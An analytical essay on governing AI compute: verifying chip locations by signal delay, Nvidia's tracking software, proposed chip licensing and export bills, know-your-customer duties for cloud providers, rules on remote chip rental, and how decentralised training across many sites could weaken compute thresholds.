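distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and every device along the way adds delay. An owner can delay the answer but can't make light travel faster.

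The method works better in countries farther from China. The nearest part of China is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that responds to a landmark there within 19 milliseconds can't be in China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, which lowers the limit to 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay. Near a border, officials would need either an inspector or a landmark very close to the data centre.

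A slow reply is hard to interpret. If a chip takes 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, it could be in Shanghai, or across town on a badly routed connection. The check can confirm that a chip is close to where it belongs, but it can't show where a missing chip has gone. It also can't show who is using the chip, which may be serving a Chinese customer from a lawful address in Malaysia.

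### Idle chips, silence and physical access

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check. A smuggled chip is likely to be unresponsive, but so is a lawful one that is in a warehouse, under repair or waiting for a new building to get power. In an invented example, a company exports 100,000 chips, smugglers divert 2,000 of them, and none of the diverted chips respond. An inspector who picked chips at random would find a diverted one 2 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the lawful chips are also unresponsive in a given month, 29 per cent of the 6,900 unresponsive chips are diverted. If only 1 per cent of the lawful chips are still unresponsive after six months, the diverted share rises to 67 per cent. These checks can therefore help inspectors choose which chips to look for, but a missing response doesn't prove an offence.

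Whoever holds the chip may also tamper with it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify the secret key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They think chips probably need better tamper protection before such checks can withstand a determined state. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly.

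CSET compared signal delay with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip, such as satellite positioning. It required a good method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only signal delay and physical inspections met all four conditions. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, though every scenario shares the model's assumptions. Feldgoise still says signal delay has serious limitations and recommends following up its leads with inspections.

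*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that someone can route a location signal through another network. This is a good argument against relying on internet addresses, but a much weaker one against timed signals, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look farther away. Hoefer is more persuasive about the burden on lawful companies, which would have to install the system and deal with false alarms while smugglers looked for ways around it.

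### Whether Nvidia can locate its chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet the requirements, but never put it in writing. He told this to *MIT Technology Review*, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

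Nvidia's products are better evidence than a private conversation. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips, and told Reuters that the software could show which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, so that the Commerce Department can audit the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each GPU had the computing power of two H100s, 100,000 of them would provide only 1 per cent of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

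Nvidia can therefore locate chips whose owners cooperate, but it hasn't shown that it can locate other chips, which is harder and more useful. The new requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, but a chip resold to someone who never installs the software will disappear from the records.

### Remote licensing and disabling

Foster wants to go beyond location checks, which do not stop a diverted chip from running. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now plans to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before operating.

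A licensed chip would carry a digital permit with an expiry date and stop working if the permit lapsed. An authority would renew the permit by sending a signed message. To stop a chip, the authority would only have to withhold renewal, whereas a kill switch requires it to send a command. Shorter permits would stop diverted chips sooner but make lawful chips more vulnerable to failures at the licensing office. With 30-day permits renewed on different days, a diverted chip would run for about two weeks on average, but a week-long failure at the office would stop nearly a quarter of lawful chips. Annual permits would reduce that share to about 2 per cent but leave a diverted chip running for six months on average.

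Opponents say any location-checking mechanism creates a security hole. Nvidia says its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned the company about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. It also cites software experts who told Reuters that a company can verify location without weakening a chip's security.

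Both sides have a point, because they are often talking about different mechanisms. A chip can verify its location just by responding to a query, and someone who abused that would learn roughly where it is. Enforcing a licence requires a chip that can disable itself, so anyone who stole the licensing authority's signing key or broke into its servers might be able to halt thousands of data centres or keep smuggled chips running.

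Even monitoring software has flaws. In October the security firm Lava disclosed that an attacker without a password could crash a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool. It also found that careless installations of the tool publicly displayed the models and serial identifiers of more than 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations. About 4,700 of these GPUs, including 32 B300s, had internet addresses in China. Lava cautioned that such addresses are not definitive and do not prove a violation of export controls.

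Remote licensing would also make coercion easier. A government could use permits built into the chips to block a customer, and no provider could stop it. Foreign buyers who don't trust Washington would then have good reason to choose Huawei, even if its chips were slower.

### The Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. According to Eastland, the last lawmaker who needed to consent agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed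 a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would extend the equipment controls to foreign suppliers after a period of negotiation with allies. It would also require American permission to service restricted machines, a softer version of an earlier ban.

The Chip Security Act's wording on inventory monitoring could make it much weaker, because the act may accept inventory software that CSET found is not secure enough to count as a good check. Fleet Intelligence falls between ordinary inventory software and a secure check, since it also records network delay and signs its reports with a key in the chip. The act's strength will depend largely on the standard that the Commerce Department sets. The requirement applies only to future exports, so chips already in China will not start reporting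 their location.

Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes is narrower, saying only that the act must not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law such as Foster's could require one. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excludes consumer hardware and postpones more invasive measures until the government has studied them.

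The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on informants instead of technology. It passed the Senate in May 2026 and went to the House, but is not among the three bills Eastland lists in the defence package. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, someone whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also bar employers from dismissing or harassing employees for lawful reports.

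A $100 million fine would thus earn an informant at least $10 million. The programme costs the state little if it fails, because the fines pay for the rewards. Informants can also provide information that trade records and signal delay don't reveal, since an employee may know who really owns a shell company or why a batch of servers never arrived. When a chip is sold through a chain of intermediaries, several people have the chance to report it.

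### What lawful owners reveal

Most people and companies these measures affect are not smugglers. The measures differ considerably in how much they reveal about lawful owners and who receives that information.

| Measure | What it reveals about a lawful owner | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The buyer, destination, type and number of chips | The US government |
| Hidden tracker | The route and delivery address, without the owner's knowledge | Law enforcement |
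| Physical inspection | The number of chips, and anything else visible in the building | The inspectors |
| Signal delay | Each chip's identity, greatest possible distance and whether it is online | Whoever runs the landmarks |
| Fleet Intelligence | Each chip's identity, location, power use, temperature and configuration | Nvidia, and US auditors for identity and location |
| Operating licence | Which chips run, and under whose permit | The licensing authority |
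| Rewards for informants | Whatever an insider reports | BIS |

Measuring signal delay reveals less than any other technical measure that works after delivery, which is a strong argument for it. Scher and Thiergart note that it may disclose only a chip's general location, whereas an inspector has to enter the building. Fleet Intelligence reveals much more. It sends power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay to Nvidia's servers, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which relays *The Register*. An analyst could use several months of power data to tell when a company's cluster was busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what kind of work the chips were doing if the owner wanted to hide it.

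Nvidia is subject to American law and would hold these records for customers around the world. Whatever the current audits cover, a foreign cloud company has reason to fear that the US government will demand the records, as it demanded SWIFT's.

### Finding clusters under the licensing example

In the licensing example, the licensing office has no way to find a cluster whose operator doesn't apply. At the price implied by the 2024 smuggling estimate, 1,000 chips cost $36 million to $50 million, which many companies could afford. Requiring Nvidia and the other vendors to report large sales would reveal most such clusters, but not those assembled from resold chips. Measuring signal delay could then confirm that a licensed provider's chips were still near the declared site, without disclosing anything about its customers. Operating licences would be more powerful and far more dangerous, because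 the government could shut down a provider's chips by letting their permits expire, and the provider might find out only when the chips stopped working.

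## Controlling use through data centres and cloud accounts

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. The company that runs the data centre usually knows, because it bills its customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use this knowledge. They compare cloud companies with airlines, which already keep security plans and passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers.

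### Four roles for a compute provider

As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft. It secures the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer remains responsible for its own staff and software. The provider can do all this without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues think good current practice stops opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

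The cloud provider keeps records of customers' details and their use of chips. It already collects most of this information for billing and maintenance. Officials could use totals across customers to follow trends in AI, or request one customer's records after an incident.

As a verifier, the provider checks what customers tell it. If a developer says it is training several small models instead of one large one, the provider can compare that claim with how the chips are running. It could then report only cases where it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so the government would not receive most customers' records.

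As an enforcer, the provider refuses, slows or stops service. It can close an account immediately, but it can't reliably block a particular model within an account without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues say the US government would need new legal authority to require providers to halt training runs, and they suggest an appeals process.

### What a provider can see

| Evidence | What it shows | How a customer could disguise it |
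|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, payment details, internet address | False documents or a front company |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Almost impossible within one provider |
| Power use | When the chips are busy, and roughly how busy | Running the work less efficiently |
| Traffic between servers | Which servers share a task, and often what kind of task | Running the work less efficiently |
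| Counters inside the chips | Operations performed and use of memory | Running the work less efficiently |
| Code and data | Which model is running, on what data and for what purpose | Usually no need, since providers don't look |

From billing records alone, a provider can calculate the most compute a customer could have used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented. Most customers fall so far below any plausible compute threshold that the provider can ignore them. It can then narrow down what the remaining customers are doing by measuring power, traffic and chip activity. In interviews, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that companies often collect such measurements already to improve their service.

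A provider would have to read a developer's code or data to learn some things, such as whether the developer trained on biological sequences, which the 2023 executive order singled out, or ran a required safety test. Confidential computing may eventually remove that need. Chips such as the H100 have a protected mode that can prove to an outsider which code ran without revealing the rest. Developers have not yet shown that this works for audits in commercial use, and Scher and Thiergart have the same doubts about tampering as they do for location checks.

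### The size of a large training run

The 2023 order required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The number of chips needed is

chips = total FLOP / (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

Finishing the run in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, takes about 32,000 H100s if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak. At 30 per cent of peak, the rate used earlier for GPT-4, it takes 43,000. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000, which implies about half the useful work per chip assumed in the first estimate.

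In Nvidia's own servers, 32,000 H100 chips draw about 41 megawatts and 60,000 draw about 77 megawatts, excluding cooling. Forty-one megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 34,000 American homes. Renting the 32,000 chips for 90 days at the 2023 price would cost about $390 million, and a provider can hardly overlook a customer of that size.

Newer chips allow a smaller cluster to complete the same run. According to figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Nvidia's B300 has 3.4 times the rated performance of an H100. About 9,400 B300s could therefore complete the run if they operated as close to their peak as the H100s. As chips improve, a fixed FLOP threshold can be reached with a more modest cluster, which is easier to overlook.

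### Finding the building

A data centre that draws 40 megawatts is hard to hide. It needs an electrical substation, and usually rows of cooling units and backup generators, all of which satellites can photograph during construction. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate how much power the site draws from the number and size of its cooling units.

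Power records supply information that images can't. The application for a grid connection gives the planned capacity, often years ahead, and the meter shows how much power the site uses. A training run tends to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, while demand for an online service rises and falls through the day. Neither pattern identifies the model, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in the utility's records.

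Some governments already collect this information for other reasons. Under EU energy rules, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for only about 390 H100s in Nvidia's servers, must report their power and energy use. The first reports were due in May 2024. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

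These methods work best on companies in a government's own territory, where it can demand utility records and enter the building. Scher and Thiergart consider the harder case of one state trying to find another's secret data centres. They think tracking the chips is more reliable than searching for sites, partly because several smaller data centres may be able to work as one.

### Training is easier to recognise than inference

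The largest training runs of 2024 used tens of thousands of chips that worked at a steady rate, exchanged data among themselves in regular ways and sent little to the internet. The load on a large chatbot service rises and falls with user activity, and the service constantly receives questions and returns answers. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise both kinds of work from these patterns.

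Smaller deployments are much harder to spot. A few dozen chips running one copy of a large model look like thousands of other rentals. Even when a provider knows that a customer is running a model, it can't tell from the traffic whether the model is answering tax questions or searching transcripts of phone calls. The distinction between training and inference is also weakening. Developers now have models generate large numbers of answers during training and learn from the scores, and much of the computing in that stage is inference.

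Software can classify computing work automatically. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Classification would be harder in commercial data centres, because researchers in such studies have mostly run the work themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable, the software would catch 19 and also flag 49 lawful ones. The provider would have to ask the customers whose jobs were flagged for an explanation before it reported anyone.

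A customer can disguise a workload from the provider by changing how it runs, but this usually makes it less efficient. Halving the efficiency of the 10^26 FLOP run would add another $390 million to the bill, which might deter a company but perhaps not a government.

Scher and Thiergart describe a physical alternative that avoids classification. A data centre could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry text, so the group can serve users, but it is too slow for the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep watching them, but they would not need to see the code.

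### Rules for providers in the United States, Europe and China

The revoked executive order came closer to this scheme than any other American measure. It required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. Developers had to report large training runs, the security of the resulting models and the results of safety tests. The order did not specify how officials would check these reports.

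In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and to report foreigners who trained large models. Critics, including a federal advisory committee, objected that such broad checks would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American competitiveness. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, who can train a dangerous model just as easily.

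The department had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order that the AI reports depended on. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and which the revocation did not affect. It is unclear whether the department still intends to finish the rules.

The EU places its main duties on developers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The act does not require cloud companies to identify their AI customers or confirm what those customers report. The energy reports give regulators information about the data centre but not its users.

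China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires many online services to establish their users' real identities. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to those who offer such services to the public, not to companies that only rent out chips. Heim and colleagues also point to the National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to assist the intelligence services when directed. The Chinese state can therefore probably obtain a provider's records without a special law on compute.

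### Renting chips that may not be exported

For years, American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud computing as an export, and the industry had relied on that position for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

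INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly gained the use of about 2,300 barred Nvidia chips in Indonesia, without any smuggling, through a deal worth some $100 million. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and each of these newer chips equals a little over two H100s, the cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year and a half.

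The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. In early December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described it as a proposal that several lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. It is not among the three bills that Eastland lists in that package.

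Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule of 19 November 2026 that controls the supply of chips to the data centre instead of the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States will give companies based in China, or about twenty other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to 758 H100s, which would take about ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

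A chip seller must now obtain the results of the identity checks a data centre runs on its customers, including who owns the companies renting there. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The rule also applies to access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and to chips already in place if the data centre later rents them to a restricted customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

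BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of these arrangements, reasoning that a chip sent to Malaysia mainly for a Chinese renter was "for" that renter. National Law Review is openly sceptical, since BIS had not said so clearly before. As BIS now reads the 2023 rules, they apply only if the restricted company is the data centre's main user. Nvidia has adopted a similar test and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

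A test based on shares does little to restrict a large provider. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to a Chinese developer and pass, although 32,000 are enough for the 10^26 FLOP run. The new absolute limit covers that case, but it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company can still rent chips in those data centres unless another rule forbids it. The Remote Access Security Act would probably close this gap, since it regulates access to a chip wherever it is.

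### Splitting work, reselling and private clusters

A customer can stay below a limit on total computing by splitting its work among providers. If it used 32,000 chips for 30 days at each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model each time, no provider would record more than a third of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total, because 32,000 chips working together are easy to notice from the first day.

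A developer can also hide the rate by using several providers at once. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models, the developer of the next generation would have to split its run among more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips. This holds for a developer at the frontier, but a run only slightly over the threshold needs just two providers. Under the low November limit, 43 unconnected providers, each renting out 757 H100s, could together supply the whole 10^26 FLOP run. How well chips at separate sites can train one model is changing.

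Providers could detect split runs by comparing their records, but they are competitors, and sharing customer details may breach antitrust law or disclose trade secrets. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system for exchanging information securely while protecting customers' privacy. The system would still depend on reliable identities, because providers may not recognise a customer who uses a different front company with each provider.

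Resellers make it harder to identify the end user, as when a neocloud's records list only Microsoft as the customer. The 2024 proposal and the November rule both try to extend the duty to verify customers' identities to resellers. Each additional reseller may check badly, or may earn more by not checking.

When a company trains models on its own cluster, as Google and Meta do, it would be verifying its own claims. Both the part of the business making the claims and the part checking them benefit from rapid progress in AI. Heim and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in close partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and suggest inspections and whistleblower protection in these cases. Inspections would remove much of the saving from using intermediaries, though only a few companies would need them.

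### What customer checks cost and find in banking

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, with discouraging results. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions that together spent about $2.4 billion a year on these duties. In 2017 the banks reviewed some 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank among those that kept count, 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up from investigators.

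If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up, and each follow-up cost over $90,000. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figures omit some benefits. Investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank, and the checks may deter criminals who are never counted. But Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, reached a similar conclusion, estimating that the whole system affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Estimates of criminal money are very rough, but the true share would have to be many times higher for the system to look effective.

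Large compute rentals should be easier to check than bank payments because there are far fewer of them, each lasts for weeks, and the customer can't disguise the number of chips on its bill. Banks already investigate their riskiest clients in depth, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on the real owners. A $100,000 investigation like this would add only 0.2 per cent to the annual cost of renting 1,000 H100s. But almost any serious check on someone renting a single chip for a day, at about $134, would cost more than the sale is worth.

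Banks face penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but none for reporting too many, so they report every doubtful one and leave the government to sort them out. A rule for compute providers would create the same incentive unless it limited reports to large customers and specific grounds for suspicion.

### Other uses for a customer registry

A register of large compute customers would list companies, their real owners, their payment details, and how many chips each one uses and where. Officials might create it to find dangerous training runs. The tax authority could use the same entries to look for undeclared business, and a competition agency could use them to study the market. A minister angered by a developer's public criticism could look up every provider that serves the developer and pressure them.

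The planned American identity checks gained a second purpose before any provider had to carry them out. The 2021 order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent servers to launch attacks, and the 2023 order added reports on AI training to the same scheme. Both purposes were defensible, but the president added the second by issuing another order, without a vote in Congress.

The November rule also gives private chip sellers information about data centres' customers. Data centres must show sellers the results of their identity checks, so Nvidia may learn who rents from the companies it supplies. Some of those renters also buy chips from Nvidia's rivals. A small cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery would struggle to refuse it this information.

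European privacy law would offer only partial protection, because it mainly covers data about individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies. Officials could also use a registry to find out where to send orders under existing powers such as FISA. The US government used FISA in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to Heim and colleagues. How much of this happened would depend on who could search the registry and for what purpose.

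### Customer checks under the licensing example

The licensing example gives providers part of the record-keeping role and all of the enforcement role, but doesn't require them to secure models or verify what customers are doing. A licensed provider could host a 10^26 FLOP training run and know who was paying for it without having to report it to anyone.

Its threshold for identifying customers is also based on the wrong measure, the size of the provider's cluster. Amazon would have to check the identity of a student who rents one chip for an hour, but a developer could assemble enough compute for the large run by renting from about 32 unlicensed providers with 1,000 H100s each, without showing identification to any of them. Applying the duty to customers who rent more than a set amount, added up across linked accounts and resellers, would exempt the student. It would also cover the developer,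 provided that someone could tell that the 32 customers were the same company.

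## Whether AI work can move around the controls

Renting from 32 unlicensed providers helps a developer only if chips at 32 separate sites can train a single model. A few years ago that was too slow to be practical, but it is getting easier. A developer may also get by with less compute by using a more efficient method, copying a model another company has trained, or downloading one. If these workarounds are good enough, a state that controls every large cluster could still be unable to control AI.

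### Training one model at several sites

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put these exchanges at hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in a data centre. Internet links carry hundreds of megabits a second, hundreds of times less than the links between servers.

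The simplest way to train at several sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the data, then combine their changes after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes about eight days. The training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the exchanges alone would take 5,000 years.

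In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) as a remedy. Each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which reduces the traffic 500-fold and the time from 5,000 years to ten. The resulting model is slightly worse. In later methods, each site also shrinks its exchanges by sending only its largest changes, rounded, and saving the remainder for a later round.

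The loss grows with the number of sites. According to measurements that Epoch AI cites, eight sites need about 1.5 times as much compute as one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, then

compute needed at n sites = n^0.195 × compute needed at one site

On this formula, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute. Epoch AI offers that figure only as a naive extrapolation.

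The companies that already own large data centres have quickly adopted such methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Nvidia says it trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 per cent of the single-site speed. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) introduced a version of DeepMind's method for distant data centres that also tolerates hardware failures better. According to DeepMind figures relayed by Vucense, the chips did useful work 88 per cent of the time despite failures, compared with 27 per cent under the standard method.

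A state can still police a training run split across many sites with one order, because one company coordinates it. Officials would find the run harder to recognise from outside, since no single building draws the full power, but each building would still be large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, or more than 800 megawatts per site. That is about twenty times the 41 megawatts that a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Epoch AI also expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they spread training this widely. A rule that counts compute by company or by training run would handle such a case better than one that counts it by building.

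### Pooled runs over the internet

Kryś and colleagues treat decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips for a run, as a separate problem because there may be no company in charge to receive an order.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest such run. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. Each contributor trained alone for 30 steps and then sent one in 64 of its changes, in shortened form. Together, these measures cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold. A validating program tested the contributions on sample data and chose which ones to include. Contributors earned rewards through a blockchain.

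The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, scored 65.6 per cent. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data. It still suggests that a pooled run can match a company's model from a few years earlier.

Pluralis-8B, the training run that Avraham and colleagues describe, used much cheaper hardware. Most of the 330 machines that took part over 40 days had consumer graphics cards, and their owners joined and left as they pleased. The system divides the model into seven stages and gives each machine only one, so a card with little memory can contribute. For each unit of computing power, it did 63 per cent as much training as a centralised set of H100s.

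Two groups have claimed records on model size instead. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months before Covenant-72B. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. The developers stopped the run after about two days because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have taken seven years to process 2 trillion tokens, the amount a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of that size.

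Training compute, which is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, is a better measure of a run. The table includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |
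| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 150,000 |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest company runs. The compute used by pooled projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the compute used in frontier training had grown fivefold a year, so at those rates pooled projects would catch up in five and a half years. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for 2025, so the finished 2026 runs in the table don't yet show a 20-fold rise.

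Epoch AI thinks engineers can probably solve the problem of slow connections, but that finding enough chips will be harder. It used two very large networks as a guide. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins, had enough raw speed at its peak for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that today's pooled networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The range is wide because it depends on who will pay. Bitcoin's miners earn money directly from their machines, but contributors to a pooled model need someone to value the model.

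The gap may close sooner in the later stage of training, which consists largely of inference. Machines can generate the model's answers separately, even from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to pooling machines.

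Existing pooled runs also have enforcement points. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged their changes through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company that a court could order to close the accounts. A single program admitted every machine to the Pluralis-8B run, and the developer hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system, though several developers aim to build one. If they succeed, a state would have to find the individual contributors to stop a run.

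### Mixed and consumer hardware

Compute controls are usually based on the assumption that a serious developer needs thousands of identical, advanced chips, but that assumption is weakening. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a system that joined Nvidia chips in Quebec to AMD chips in Atlanta, with ordinary computers in Frankfurt controlling them, so three governments each had jurisdiction over only part of it. According to Vucense, DeepMind combined two generations of TPU in one run without losing performance. In Avraham and colleagues' smaller tests, training still worked when some machines were ten times as capable as others.

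Slower chips are easier to get and lower the cost of taking part, but each operation costs more on them. Cruz points out that the 16 A100s that hold one copy of Orion's model rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant contributor's eight B200s. At rated speeds, the eight B200s do about 3.6 times as much arithmetic for 2.5 times the price.

Consumer cards are weak, so a large training run would need a great many of them. If every contributor gave as much as the average one in Pluralis-8B, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.3 million contributors. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues, who add that protein simulation is very different from AI training. A large state that can't buy advanced chips may accept the extra expense, but a group of enthusiasts probably couldn't afford it.

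### How fast a compute threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore loses its hold on any particular capability, even if nobody tries to evade it. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

years until it falls tenfold = ln(10) / ln(r)

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. One of its sources, Ho et al. (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to the bottom of that range. Ho et al. measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as what they can do.

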